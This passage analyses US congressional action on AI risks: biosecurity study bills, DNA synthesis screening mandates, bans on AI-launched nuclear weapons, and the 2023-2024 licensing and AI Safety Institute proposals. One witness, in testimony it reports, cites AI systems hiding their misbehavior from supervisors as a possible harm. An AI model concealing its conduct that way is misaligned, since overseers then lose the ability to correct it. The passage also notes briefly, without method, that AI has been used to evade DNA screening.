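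Budd and Markey had meanwhile reintroduced the strategy bill on its own. The U.S. Senate's *Strategy for Public Health Preparedness and Response to Artificial Intelligence Threats* (2025), S. 501, was introduced on February 10, 2025, with the same operative text as the 2023 bill. The sponsors cited the same two studies and added a *Wall Street Journal* report that the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek had given instructions for a biological attack. They did not mention RAND's finding, published a year earlier, that chatbots had made no measurable difference to the risk. The Senate referred the bill to HELP the day it was introduced, and in June 2026 Congress Docket's *Strategy for Public Health Preparedness and Response to Artificial Intelligence Threats* (2025) still listed that referral as the last action. As of early December 2026, the bill had not become law.

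### The Generative AI Terrorism Risk Assessment Act

Of the bills ordering studies, H.R. 1736 went furthest. August Pfluger, a Texas Republican who chairs the House counterterrorism subcommittee, introduced it with two other Republicans, and Pablo Hernández, a Democrat from Puerto Rico, later joined them. The bill would require the Department of Homeland Security to assess each year how terrorist organizations use generative AI. The assessments would cover extremist propaganda and attempts to develop dangerous weapons, according to Quiver Quantitative's *H.R. 1736*.

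The House passed the Generative AI Terrorism Risk Assessment Act on November 19, 2025, under suspension of the rules and by voice vote, so there is no record of how each member voted. The Senate received the bill the next day and referred it to its homeland security committee. As of September 2026, LegiScan's *Generative AI Terrorism Risk Assessment Act* (2025) listed no further action.

Concern about propaganda seems to have mattered at least as much as concern about weapons in winning this vote. When Pfluger promoted the bill, he talked about a "digital battlefield", and Texas Scorecard's *Legislation to Combat AI Threats by Terrorists Unanimously Passes US House* described groups such as ISIS and al Qaeda using AI to make text, images and video that encourage attacks. The bill is therefore weak evidence that the House was worried about AI-assisted pandemics. Its supporters acknowledged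 how little they knew in a committee substitute that Pfluger offered, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 1736*, which describes the challenges as "not well understood".

### The House hearing of December 2025

Four weeks after that vote, on December 17, the House Energy and Commerce Committee's oversight subcommittee held a hearing on AI and biology. Its chairman, John Joyce, a Pennsylvania Republican and physician, praised what AI was doing for drug discovery. He also said that the government had to keep assessing whether its safeguards were adequate, according to the committee's *O&I Subcommittee Holds Hearing on AI and Biotechnology*.

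In the excerpts on that page, which the committee's Republican majority chose, members accept that the risk is real but look for remedies other than rules for AI companies. Crenshaw, who had sponsored the House version of the 2023 assessment bill, said members had talked a lot about "scary things" and asked instead how AI could help find biological threats. Russ Fulcher of Idaho asked which parts of President Trump's May 2025 order on biological research would do most to stop an attack. Diana Harshbarger of Tennessee asked about early warning signs of misuse.

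The Democrats also accepted the risk, but they criticized the administration. Frank Pallone of New Jersey, the full committee's senior Democrat, had "very real concerns" about AI and bioweapons. But Pallone (2025) complained in *Opening Statement as Prepared for Delivery* that Republicans would hold a hearing on "hypothetical future threats" and not on an ongoing measles outbreak in at least 13 states. Yvette Clarke of New York, the subcommittee's ranking member, blamed Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. for gutting the department's workforce and leaving the country less prepared for any pandemic, natural or created by AI. Clarke (2025), in a statement with the same title, also asked how anyone could take bipartisan talk of AI risk seriously when Trump had just issued an order to punish states that regulate AI. Pallone argued that the order would increase the biosecurity risk.

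Members of both parties could agree that AI might help someone make a biological weapon and still disagree about nearly all of its implications. The dispute also complicated the Markey-Budd approach, because S. 501 would give the job of writing the strategy to the department that Clarke accused Kennedy of gutting.

Jassi Pannu of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security was a witness before the subcommittee. Pannu (2025) wrote in *Examining Biosecurity at the Intersection of AI and Biology* that leading AI companies test how much their models could help an attacker and may share the results with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal testing body, but that no federal law requires them to. She was more troubled by specialized biological models, which researchers train on genetic sequences or protein structures. Developers often released these without basic safety checks.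 She thought future versions might help design viruses worse than any in nature, whereas chatbots mainly increase the number of people who could carry out an attack.

Pannu asked Congress to give the center the authority to define which biological capabilities are dangerous and the resources to test for them. She directed most of her recommendations at federal agencies. The clearest duty she proposed for companies applied to makers of synthetic DNA.

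### Why the screening bills regulate DNA suppliers

A laboratory can order custom DNA online by sending a supplier the sequence it wants. Before shipping, a supplier that screens orders uses software to compare the sequence with those from dangerous pathogens and toxins, and verifies that the customer has a legitimate use for the DNA. More than 30 leading companies had voluntarily committed to screening by the time of the hearing, but a company that skips these checks can undercut those that pay for them.

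The argument for requiring suppliers to screen for dangerous sequences is that a design on a computer cannot infect anyone. An attacker who gets a sequence from a chatbot, a specialized biological model or a published paper still has to turn it into physical material, a step Pannu called the "digital-to-physical barrier". Screening works the same way whichever model the attacker used, including open-source models that anyone can run without the developer's safeguards and foreign models that Congress would struggle to regulate. The legal question is also more manageable, because a regulator has to decide which sequences are dangerous and whether a supplier checked for them, but not how much a model adds to an attacker's abilities.

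Senators Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, introduced the strongest of these bills on January 29, 2026. The *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*, S. 3741, would give the Commerce Department a year to write binding rules for anyone who makes and sells synthetic DNA or RNA to people in the United States, or who sells them the machines for making it. The rules would cover an AI developer only if it also sold those products.

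Suppliers would have to screen both orders and customers, and the rules would include a system for catching buyers who split an order for a dangerous sequence among several suppliers. Auditors would test suppliers at random with suspicious orders. A violation could cost an individual up to $500,000 and a company $750,000. To limit the burden, Commerce would exempt clearly harmless sequences from customer checks and let suppliers speed up orders from universities with good records.

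The bill does not contain the words "artificial intelligence", but its supporters connected it to AI. In *Cotton, Klobuchar Intro Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act*, Giovanni Rocco, writing for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, described the bill as a response to fears that AI makes it easier to design and acquire dangerous sequences. A senator can support the bill without sharing those fears, which partly explains its appeal. In *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, Hopkins (2026) credits the policy's momentum to bipartisan national security concerns, biosecurity incidents, and an industry that wants the requirements in law.

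The White House moved first. On November 5, 2026, 15 months after a deadline Trump had set, it issued a screening policy for buyers who receive federal life sciences funding. Two biosecurity specialists compared it with the legislation in the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*. The main differences from the Cotton-Klobuchar bill are these:

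| | White House policy | S. 3741 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Recipients of federal life sciences money, who may buy only from certified suppliers | Every supplier selling to US customers |
| Penalty | Loss of funding, and up to five years' ineligibility for more | Court orders, and damages of up to $750,000 |
| When it takes full effect | October 2027 | Commerce has one year after enactment to write the rules |
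| How it could end | A later administration can revise it | Repeal or amendment by Congress |

A supplier with only private customers has little reason to follow the White House policy. The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants Congress to merge S. 3741 with a House bill, H.R. 10197, and pass the result early in the next Congress, which suggests that its specialists no longer expect the current Congress to pass the legislation.

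Screening does nothing about chemical weapons, which were half the subject of the original Markey-Budd assessment. Better AI models could also make screening less effective, since researchers have used AI tools to rewrite genetic sequences so that screening software misses them. The Cotton-Klobuchar bill would fund research on predicting what an unfamiliar sequence does, and the Nuclear Threat Initiative wants the government to test screening software against AI-designed sequences. If screening still falls behind, Congress would have to return to overseeing the models themselves.

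### Whether study mandates are worth having

A skeptic would say that supporting the study bills took little commitment. The bills cost little, gave AI companies nothing to oppose, and let their sponsors tell voters that they had acted on a frightening subject. The HELP Committee's changes to Markey's proposals support this view. The committee kept a reduced version of the study and turned mandatory DNA screening into guidance. Budd and Markey also used the same evidence in 2025 as in 2023, which suggests that they had not worked much on the question in between.

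Supporters answer that Congress needs to understand a danger before it can write sensible rules. Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists made this case for the assessment bill in 2023, saying that threats often come from unexpected places and that the government should identify them early. An annual assessment like Pfluger's would also oblige an agency to keep employees who know the subject. The lack of such employees was a common complaint at the 2023 hearings.

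The Cotton-Klobuchar bill is the best evidence for this argument. Its drafters said that studies by the Government Accountability Office, the national biotechnology commission and several administrations had already found gaps in federal oversight. Evans, Lim and Jeffery (2026) write in *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026 is a Major Step* that the commission's recommendations helped inspire the bill. Studies did lead to a proposal with penalties in this case, but they covered biology oversight rather than how much AI models help an attacker.

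But Markey and Eshoo had already proposed mandatory screening in July 2023, two and a half years earlier, so a lack of knowledge cannot explain most of the delay. The later bill is more careful about split orders, audits and exemptions, and further study may have helped with that.

The government can also study the subject without a new statute. Executive Order 14110 had the Defense Department commission a National Academies study on biosecurity while the HELP Committee's version sat on the Senate calendar. In July 2026 the White House announced a group of agencies to monitor how AI is changing biology, as reported in Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026). That September, two House Science Committee chairmen wrote to the Energy Department and other agencies to ask what the agencies were doing about biosecurity. The 2025 laboratory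 trial, the most informative experiment on uplift so far, had private backers.

A statute could give the government access to information that companies would rather keep private. Neither Markey-Budd bill would have let HHS demand a developer's test results, so it would have had to rely on published work and whatever companies chose to share. A more useful mandate would order experiments that measure how much AI helps people make these weapons, and would require developers to hand over their own findings. The disclosure requirement would be binding on AI companies, so the bill would probably lose some of the support that comes easily without it.

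## The bill to keep AI out of nuclear launch decisions

On April 26, 2023, three months before he and Budd announced their study bills, Markey and three House members announced a bill to stop the US government from letting AI launch a nuclear weapon. It addressed AI in command of weapons, a different danger from the one in the study bills. The House sponsors were Democrats Ted Lieu of California and Don Beyer of Virginia and Republican Ken Buck of Colorado. Markey said that only people, "not robots", should be able to command and launch such weapons (MeriTalk, 2023). Stuart Russell raised the same danger at the Senate hearing that July.

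### What the bill would forbid

The enforceable part of the U.S. Senate's *Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act of 2023* (2023) is a single sentence. It bars the government from spending federal funds, in any fiscal year, to use an autonomous weapons system "that is not subject to meaningful human control" to launch a nuclear weapon or to select or engage targets in order to launch one.

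The bill takes its definition of an autonomous weapons system from the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09. The definition covers a weapon that can choose and attack targets by itself after someone has switched it on. The bill defines meaningful human control as human control over the selection and engagement of targets and over the time, location and manner of use. If software chose the target and an officer chose only the moment of launch, the system would not meet the definition of meaningful human control.

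Congress controls federal spending, so denying money for an activity effectively prohibits it. The bill has no waiver for emergencies, but it bars spending only on the use of such a system and does not clearly stop the Pentagon from researching or building one.

The bill mentions artificial intelligence in its title, its findings and a nonbinding "sense of Congress" that AI should not make any decision to launch a nuclear weapon. The funding ban does not mention AI. It has no compute threshold and would cover a simple program connected to a missile as well as an advanced model, so a member of Congress could support the bill without wanting any oversight of frontier models.

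### The policy already in place

The Pentagon had already promised, in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, to keep a human "in the loop" for every action critical to informing or carrying out the president's decisions to start or stop using nuclear weapons. The bill quotes that promise, along with the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an advisory panel created by Congress. The commission wanted the United States to affirm publicly that only humans can authorize the use of nuclear weapons, and to seek similar commitments from Russia and China.

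The bill covers less than the Pentagon's policy, although news coverage described it as writing that policy into law. The review requires a human in the loop for actions that *inform* the president's decision, which would include judging whether a radar signal is an incoming missile. The funding ban would not apply to a system that makes this judgment, because such a system neither launches a weapon nor selects a target.

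The bill would be harder to change than a nuclear posture review, which each administration can write for itself, or Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon can rewrite. It fixes the directive's definition of an autonomous weapons system as of the day of enactment, so a later rewrite of the directive could not narrow the ban.

### How a funding ban became a statement of policy

The House version attracted 20 Democratic and five Republican cosponsors, but the House took no action on it after its introduction, according to the American Institute of Physics page *Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023). Markey's Senate version had no Republican cosponsors, only Democrats Elizabeth Warren and Jeff Merkley and independent Bernie Sanders. Both versions died when that Congress ended in January 2025.

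The sponsors also tried to pass the ban through the annual defense act. In 2023 Markey offered it as an amendment, alongside others that would have moved money from nuclear weapons to vaccine research, Fox News reported. Lieu had bipartisan support for an amendment in the House, but the funding ban did not become law that way either.

Congress did put a related principle into the defense act for fiscal year 2025, which Biden signed in December 2024. Section 1638, reproduced in AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, begins with a sense of Congress that AI offers opportunities to strengthen the security of early warning and communications networks, improve planning and model the behavior of weapons in the stockpile. Congress also urges care that these tools do not make the country's most critical weapons easier to compromise. The section then states as policy that the use of AI "should not compromise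 the integrity of nuclear safeguards", including the principle of "requiring positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" to use nuclear weapons. This means a person has to act for a launch to go ahead, so a system that launched unless somebody stopped it would violate the principle.

| Subject | The 2023 bill | Section 1638 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal form | Forbids spending | Declares US policy |
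| Launch | No launch by an autonomous system without meaningful human control | AI should not compromise the principle that people must act to carry out the president's decision |
| Choosing targets | Forbidden without meaningful human control | Not mentioned |
| Confirming that an order is genuine | Not mentioned | AI should not compromise this |
| Early warning and planning | Not mentioned | Congress sees opportunities and urges care |
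| Definitions | Autonomous weapons system; meaningful human control | None |
| Outcome | Died in January 2025 | Law since December 2024 |

Section 1638 covers some things that the bill left out, such as the danger that AI might corrupt the process for confirming a presidential order. But it is a statement of policy, which is only a little stronger than a finding. It forbids nothing outright, whereas a funding ban would impose a duty on the Pentagon. If the Pentagon ignored the section, members of Congress could complain that it had departed from national policy, but they could not point to any prohibited spending.

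Supporters described the section in stronger terms. The Center for AI Policy's *FY 2025's NDAA Is a Valuable Yet Incomplete Accomplishment* said it kept nuclear weapons under "meaningful human control", but that phrase comes from the failed bill and is not in Section 1638. Encode, an advocacy group that had helped develop the section, called it the country's first policy on AI in nuclear command in *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA*. The 2022 review had already set such a policy, though a later administration can replace a review but not an act of Congress.

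Biden and Chinese president Xi Jinping agreed at a meeting in Peru in November 2024 that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Nextgov's *FY2025 NDAA angles to enhance DOD's AI and quantum sciences capabilities* (2024) connected Section 1638 to this agreement when the final text of the defense act came out the following month. The agreement partly met the AI commission's recommendation, though it did not include Russia. It was a political commitment rather than a treaty, and it gave neither country a way to verify the other's compliance.

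Congress has written binding rules about nuclear forces. Every defense act since fiscal 2017 has prohibited the Air Force from deploying fewer than 400 intercontinental ballistic missiles, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *What's New for Nukes in the New NDAA?*. The fiscal 2026 act moved that minimum into the permanent US Code. Basumallik and colleagues analyze AI provisions from the same act, and none of those provisions deals with nuclear launch.

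### Objections to a ban

Policy already required a human in the loop, so the most obvious objection to a ban is that it would be redundant. Kasperowicz's *Lawmakers rattled by AI-launched nukes, demand 'human control' in defense policy bill* reports that AI advisers at US Central Command had said in April 2023 that they wanted AI to assess data faster and offer options while humans kept the final say in tactical decisions. The sponsors acknowledged the existing policy but wanted to protect the launch process from "any future change in policy", according to their press release, which Framingham Source reprinted. IFLScience noted that existing rules forbade autonomous launch but that no law did.

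Events in 2026 made this answer more persuasive. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) recounts that in January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the Pentagon to require AI vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models, and that in June, Trump ordered a rewrite of Directive 3000.09. Neither instruction was specifically about nuclear launch. But the "any lawful use" standard makes the difference between policy and law very important, because a use that only Pentagon policy forbids is still lawful. The funding ban would have made autonomous launch unlawful, but Section 1638 probably does not, since its wording is only that AI "should not" do so.

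A second objection is that a statute is hard to amend if technology or military needs change. Basumallik and colleagues raise this about autonomous weapons rules in general. They suggest letting the Pentagon keep some power to waive the rules, or making detailed rules expire after a year or two so that Congress has to review them. Nuclear planners might also want an automatic response in case an attack killed everyone authorized to order one.

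The clearest reply came from Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat who introduced her own ban in March 2026. *AI Guardrails Act 1 Pager* (Office of Senator Slotkin, 2026) argues that some decisions must stay with humans "regardless of the merits of AI-enabled decision-making". On this view, it would not matter if software someday made better launch decisions than people. An expiry date makes less sense for a nuclear ban than for detailed testing rules, because the ban would lapse if Congress failed to act.

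The third objection is harder to answer. A president may have only minutes to decide and would rely on reports from other people or their software. If those people used AI to assess whether an attack was under way, rank the possible responses and recommend one, the president would still make the decision, but the AI's output might largely determine it. The 2023 bill requires human control over target selection but does not specify how much a person must know, or how much time they must have, for that control to be meaningful. A planner who approved a target list generated by software might or might not satisfy the definition.

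The sponsors' text addresses this only in part, by covering the choice of targets as well as the launch. Section 1638 is more favorable to decision-support tools and calls only for care. A June 2026 bill from Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat, addresses the problem more directly. It would ban AI in nuclear targeting and class as "high-consequence" both any military use of AI in nuclear command, control and communications and AI that supports urgent military decisions (U.S. Senate, 2026).

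### The ban returns in 2026

On June 8, 2026, Senators Chris Coons of Delaware and Jack Reed of Rhode Island, both Democrats, introduced a broad bill on military AI. The *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026) would bar the defense secretary from using autonomy or AI "for the decision to initiate the launch of a nuclear weapon" unless another statute allows it, so the Pentagon could not make an exception without Congress. The bill exempts some weapons, including mines and certain defenses against incoming attacks, from its general requirements, but not from the nuclear prohibition.

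The Republican majority on the Senate Armed Services Committee accepted much of this text into its draft of the fiscal 2027 defense act, which the committee finished on June 10. According to Liang, the draft prohibits using AI or autonomy for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. This direct prohibition would bind the Pentagon, as the 2023 funding ban would have. It does not depend on a definition of meaningful human control, but it leaves out the 2023 bill's restriction on choosing targets.

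The House version is weaker because it would require the Pentagon to update its directive on autonomous weapons but leave more of the details to the department. The House passed its defense bill by 216 votes to 212, with 205 Democrats and seven Republicans opposed, according to the Washington Examiner's *House passes $1.14 trillion defense policy bill amid Iran war*. In the Senate, a vote to begin debate on the defense act failed on July 14, with 50 senators in favor and 46 against. MeriTalk reported that Schumer had objected to Trump's military actions involving Iran and to the bill's total cost. The nuclear provision was therefore delayed by a dispute unrelated to AI. When Cooper and Burke compared the two chambers' versions in mid-October, the ban still had to pass the full Senate and stay in the bill through negotiations with the House.

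### Why agreement came easily

Section 1638 passed as part of a defense act that members had many other reasons to support, so its passage is weak evidence of what each of them thought about AI and nuclear weapons. Still, the committees had little reason to fight over it. It restated what the Pentagon was already promising to do, and it applied to the government, so AI companies did not have to test a model, report anything or delay a release. Even the stricter funding ban would at most have kept them from selling a launch system that the Pentagon said it did not want.

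The texts that advanced also endorsed military AI. Section 1638 lists the technology's benefits before its dangers, and the Coons-Reed bill would make it Pentagon policy to "maximize uses" of autonomy and AI, with human oversight. The 2023 bill does not endorse military AI, and its findings quote an argument by Human Rights Watch and a Harvard clinic that robots lack the compassion and mercy needed to treat people humanely. A senator who wanted the military to adopt AI quickly could support the later texts more comfortably.

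The rule also leaves the president's own power to order a nuclear strike unchanged, so members of Congress who want to preserve that power can still support the rule. Twelve days before announcing the AI bill, Markey and Lieu reintroduced a separate bill to forbid any president from launching a nuclear strike without prior authorization from Congress, according to the Office of Senator Markey's *Bill would prevent any American president from launching a nuclear first strike* (2023). Slotkin's office, by contrast, defended her AI ban by saying that the decision "should remain solely with the Commander in Chief, not machines".

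## The broader AI safety proposals of 2023 and 2024

The 118th Congress, which ended in January 2025, also considered AI proposals that did not depend on the danger of weapons. Senators from both parties wrote the four below in the same months that their colleagues were hearing about biological attacks, but none of the four became law.

| Proposal | Main concerns | Who would have to act | Senate backers | Furthest stage |
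|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blumenthal-Hawley outline, September 2023 | Privacy, civil rights, deepfakes, elections, children | AI companies, which would need licenses | 1 Democrat, 1 Republican | Still a draft outline a year later |
| Thune-Klobuchar bill (S. 3312), November 2023 | Harm to safety or constitutional rights when AI makes important decisions | Companies that deploy AI, and the developers that supply them | 4 Democrats, 4 Republicans | Left committee and reached the Senate calendar |
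| AI Safety Institute bill (S. 4178), April 2024 | US leadership; weak standards and tests | Federal agencies | 3 Democrats, 3 Republicans, 1 independent | Won committee approval |
| Senate working group's roadmap, May 2024 | Many, with an emphasis on research funding | Senate committees, by writing bills | 2 Democrats, 2 Republicans | Published, with no legal force |

### A license for advanced models

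Blumenthal and Hawley released their outline about six weeks after Amodei warned their subcommittee about biological weapons. The text is in AGORA's *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023). Companies would have to register with a new independent oversight body if they were developing a sophisticated general-purpose model, such as GPT-4, or a model for a high-risk use, such as facial recognition. To get a license, they would need programs to manage risk, test models before release, govern data and report harmful incidents. The oversight body could audit applicants. Victims could sue, and Congress would clarify that Section 230, the law that shields online platforms from liability for what their users post, does not apply to AI.

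The outline does not mention biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. Its national security section aims to keep advanced models and hardware away from China, Russia and other adversaries. The harms it names include fake sexual images, child abuse material and election interference. An oversight body with these powers could also have required tests for weapons knowledge, but the senators did not give that as a reason to create one.

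At a September 12 hearing on the outline, Blumenthal said he hoped to have legislation by the end of the year (Miller, 2023, in *Transcript*). He had given a Connecticut news site the more modest goal of a "detailed legislative proposal" by then, according to Inside Privacy (2023).

Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told the senators he supported both licenses and an independent agency. William Dally, chief scientist of the chipmaker Nvidia, accepted that AI services in high-risk sectors might need stricter licensing, but called uncontrollable artificial general intelligence "science fiction, not reality". He also argued that no country or company controls a choke point in AI development, so American rules would not work without cooperation from others. Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor at Boston University, called audits, assessments and certifications "half measures" because companies turn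 them into box-checking exercises.

IBM opposed licensing outright. Chris Padilla, its vice president for government affairs, wanted the courts to hold developers and users liable for harm instead, according to Roll Call's *Downplaying AI’s existential risks is a fatal error, some say*. He also argued that a large community of developers examining open-source models would find more dangers than one company checking its own product. IBM's and Microsoft's positions both suited their businesses, since IBM promoted open-source AI and Microsoft relied on OpenAI's proprietary models.

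In September 2024 Blumenthal was still calling the outline a "draft framework". It had never become a bill that a committee could amend and vote on.

### Self-certification instead of a license

John Thune, a South Dakota Republican, and Amy Klobuchar introduced a milder bill in November 2023. They argued that letting companies certify their own compliance would create fewer government bottlenecks than licensing and allow more innovation, MeriTalk (2023) reported. Roger Wicker, a Mississippi Republican and one of the first cosponsors, called the bill a "light-touch framework" in *Thune, Klobuchar Lead Commerce Committee Colleagues in Introducing Bipartisan AI Bill* (2023), from Thune's office. IBM endorsed the bill.

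The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act of 2023* (2023) regulated AI according to its use. In the version that left committee, a "high-impact" system makes decisions about people's access to housing, jobs, credit, health care and similar services. A "critical-impact" system makes or helps make decisions about collecting biometric data without consent, running critical infrastructure, or criminal justice. In either case, the use must also pose a significant risk to safety or violate people's rights.

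A company deploying a critical-impact system would have to assess its risks at least 30 days before release. It would then have 90 days after finishing the assessment to report to the Commerce Department, so the report could arrive up to two months after the release. The department could not block a release based on the report, but it could set testing standards, and companies would have to certify that they met them. Each violation could cost a company $300,000 or twice the value of the product, whichever was greater. If the violation was intentional, the department could ban the company from deploying such systems.

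Under the bill, a chatbot would not count as a critical-impact system merely because it could explain how to make a pathogen. The bill therefore did little about weapons risk. It did not do much more about loss of control, though its sponsors wanted the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency, to support standard methods for detecting unexpected behavior in AI systems.

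Even so, four Republicans sponsored the bill, which would have imposed binding duties on AI companies, backed by fines. They did not need a weapons argument to support regulation, but their bill would not have let officials stop a release after reviewing a company's assessment.

The Senate Commerce Committee approved the bill by voice vote on July 31, 2024, according to the committee's *Executive Session* (2024). The committee's chair, Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, did not formally report it to the Senate until December 18, sixteen days before that Congress ended. FastDemocracy's *Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act of 2024* lists the bill's placement on the Senate calendar that day as the last action.

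### A legal basis for the AI Safety Institute

The Biden administration created the US AI Safety Institute within NIST in 2023, but no statute protected it. Its future was in doubt after the 2024 election because Trump's campaign platform had promised to repeal the executive order behind it, according to NOTUS's *Republicans and Democrats Hope for a Crumb of AI Legislation*.

Cantwell and Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, had introduced a bill in April 2024 to establish the institute in law. Their Future of AI Innovation Act would have the institute work with companies and federal agencies on voluntary guidelines and standards. NIST, the Energy Department and the National Science Foundation would also create testbeds where companies could check what their systems could and could not do, MeriTalk reported. The bill's stated aim was to keep the United States ahead in a "global race" to develop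 AI, so a senator could support it without believing that AI might cause a catastrophe.

The Senate Commerce Committee's *Commerce Committee Passes Bipartisan Bill to Ensure U.S. Leads Global AI Innovation* lists the bill's seven leading sponsors, including Republicans Marsha Blackburn and Wicker. OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft endorsed the bill shortly before the markup, according to the newsletter Transformer. The committee approved it by voice vote at the same meeting as the Thune-Klobuchar bill.

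Members of both parties and both chambers hoped to pass a version during the lame-duck session, the weeks between the election and the new Congress. NOTUS reported that Republicans were more optimistic and saw the annual defense act as one way to pass it. No version passed, even though the bill placed no duties on AI companies.

### The Senate roadmap

In May 2024 Schumer, Heinrich, Rounds and Young published a roadmap for AI policy, drawing on their 2023 Insight Forums. They wanted Congress to spend $32 billion a year on non-defense AI as soon as possible. They left most of the bill-writing to the committees, as National Journal's *Senators release bipartisan AI regulatory framework, but legislation remains far away* reported.

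Roll Call concluded that the roadmap "largely sidestepped" the threat that AI might pose to humanity. It found a single mention of existential risk in the roadmap and its accompanying material, a note that some participants in one forum were "quite concerned" about severe harm from AI while others were more optimistic. The senators gave weapons somewhat more attention. Their spending priorities included money for federal agencies to assess and reduce CBRN threats that AI could make worse. The Markey-Budd bills took a similar approach.

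Romney thought this was too little. He told Roll Call that nobody in the United States had taken any regulatory action to restrict conduct that could have "existential, or health, or other serious consequences". He and three colleagues had proposed such restrictions a month before the roadmap. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official at the Center for a New American Security, had warned in a recent report that if Congress waited for concrete harm, regulation would almost certainly come too late.

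One explanation for the omission, according to Roll Call, was that parts of the industry considered these fears overblown. IBM's chief privacy officer, Christina Montgomery, had told participants at one of Schumer's meetings that she did not think AI was an existential risk and that the country did not need a licensing regime. IBM and its subsidiaries had spent $5.6 million lobbying Congress the year before, on AI and other subjects. But lobbying is probably only part of the explanation. The experts at the December forum had disagreed about existential risk, which gave four senators writing a joint document a reason to leave it out.

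Even members who took the danger seriously did not know what to require. Lieu had signed a 2023 statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war, and was then pursuing his rule on nuclear launches. But he told Roll Call that stopping an AI model from helping someone build a chemical or biological weapon could get "very complicated", and that he and his colleagues were "still gathering data".

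### The hearing of former insiders

Blumenthal and Hawley tried to revive the broader case for overseeing AI on September 17, 2024, with a hearing for people who had worked inside AI companies. The witnesses were Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board; William Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher; Margaret Mitchell, who had worked at Google; and David Evan Harris, who had worked at Meta. Hendrix (2024), *Transcript*, records their testimony.

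Toner wanted senators to take artificial general intelligence (AGI) seriously, a term that usually refers to AI about as capable as a human. She said that many people in the leading companies expected AGI within 10 or 20 years, that some thought it could be one to three years away, and that many of the same people believed it could lead to human extinction. She did not claim to know how soon it would arrive or how hard it would be to control AI smarter than humans, and she intended her proposals to help whatever the answers were. She asked for transparency rules, research on measuring AI and making it safe, outside audits, protection for whistleblowers, more technical expertise in government, and clearer liability.

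She also gave an example of a company's internal safeguards failing. OpenAI and Microsoft had set up a joint board to review the safety of releases, but Microsoft launched GPT-4 to tens of thousands of users in India without the board's approval.

Saunders thought it was plausible that AGI could be built in as little as three years. He had resigned in February because he had lost faith that OpenAI would make responsible decisions about AGI. He said that for long periods, security flaws would have let him or hundreds of other employees steal the company's most advanced models, including GPT-4. He wanted independent tests before and after release.

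Saunders also said that o1, which OpenAI had announced a few days earlier, was the first model to "show steps towards biological weapons risk", because it could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat. This was a narrower claim than Amodei's forecast, which was about enabling beginners to succeed. Saunders gave biological weapons as one example of what could go wrong with AGI, along with cyberattacks and systems that hide their misbehavior from the people supervising them.

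Mitchell and Harris broadened the agenda further. Mitchell wanted research funding and a requirement that companies document how they build and test their systems. Harris argued that voluntary promises don't work, and described a metaphor he knew from two large technology companies, in which regulators are a bear chasing the companies. The bear eats only the slowest, so a company just has to stay ahead of one competitor.

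Saunders and Harris both praised the outline at the hearing. But witnesses had also supported it a year earlier, and Congress now had only a few months left in its term.

### Why the proposals stopped

Party division alone cannot explain these failures, since all four proposals had backers from both parties and the two that reached a markup passed committee by voice vote. The committee held a recorded vote on only one AI bill that day, approving it 19 to 7, and that bill concerned resources for AI research rather than duties on companies. A voice vote is weaker evidence of support than a roll call, but it suggests that opponents did not expect to win.

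The demand for a new agency hurt the outline most. The agency would have had power over some of the country's largest companies, and even sympathetic senators wondered whether officials could do the job. Dick Durbin, the Illinois Democrat who chaired the Judiciary Committee, asked at the September 2024 hearing how the government could regulate the industry without a technical team at least close to matching the companies' own. Thune and Klobuchar avoided this problem by using the Commerce Department and self-certification.

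Committee jurisdiction mattered less directly. The outline came from a Judiciary subcommittee, while the Commerce Committee handled the bills on self-certification and the Safety Institute. There is little sign that the two committees fought over the subject. But Commerce, whose senior Republican was Ted Cruz of Texas, became more important when the roadmap left the details to committees. Axios (2024) observed on the eve of the July markup that starker differences were emerging as committees took up those details.

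Cruz's main economic objection was that regulation would slow American companies and let China take the lead. Heilweil reported for FedScoop that at the markup Cruz accused companies of using "absurd exaggeration" to push for laws that would favor them. Hawley, also a Republican, was more skeptical of the China argument. In September he asked Toner why competition with China should not be an excuse for doing nothing. She answered that China regulated its own AI industry heavily, was struggling to keep up, and had trouble getting advanced chips. She added that light rules might even help American companies by making consumers trust AI more. Her answer weakens the claim that any regulation would let China take the lead, but it does not show that a licensing system would burden American companies only slightly.

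The fight over bias was more partisan. Cruz proposed replacing the Safety Institute bill with a text that included a ten-year moratorium on AI regulations stemming from Biden's executive order, the White House's "AI Bill of Rights" and similar documents. His text would also have barred federal agencies from work involving the idea that the United States is "fundamentally racist or sexist", and required Congress to approve all major AI rules from the Commerce Department. Axios noted that it had no cosponsors. The committee voted down Cruz's attempt to eliminate the executive order but accepted several of his other amendments. One would require the president to prohibit federal agencies from issuing guidance that AI systems should be "designed in an equitable way", according to Transformer.

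Cruz still opposed the Safety Institute bill after these concessions. In December, Axios (2024) reported that he saw it as an extension of the Biden administration's approach to regulation. The industry's endorsements did not reassure him, since he already suspected large companies of seeking rules that suited them. An aide to a senior Senate Republican made a similar complaint, pointing to former technology employees who had taken government jobs.

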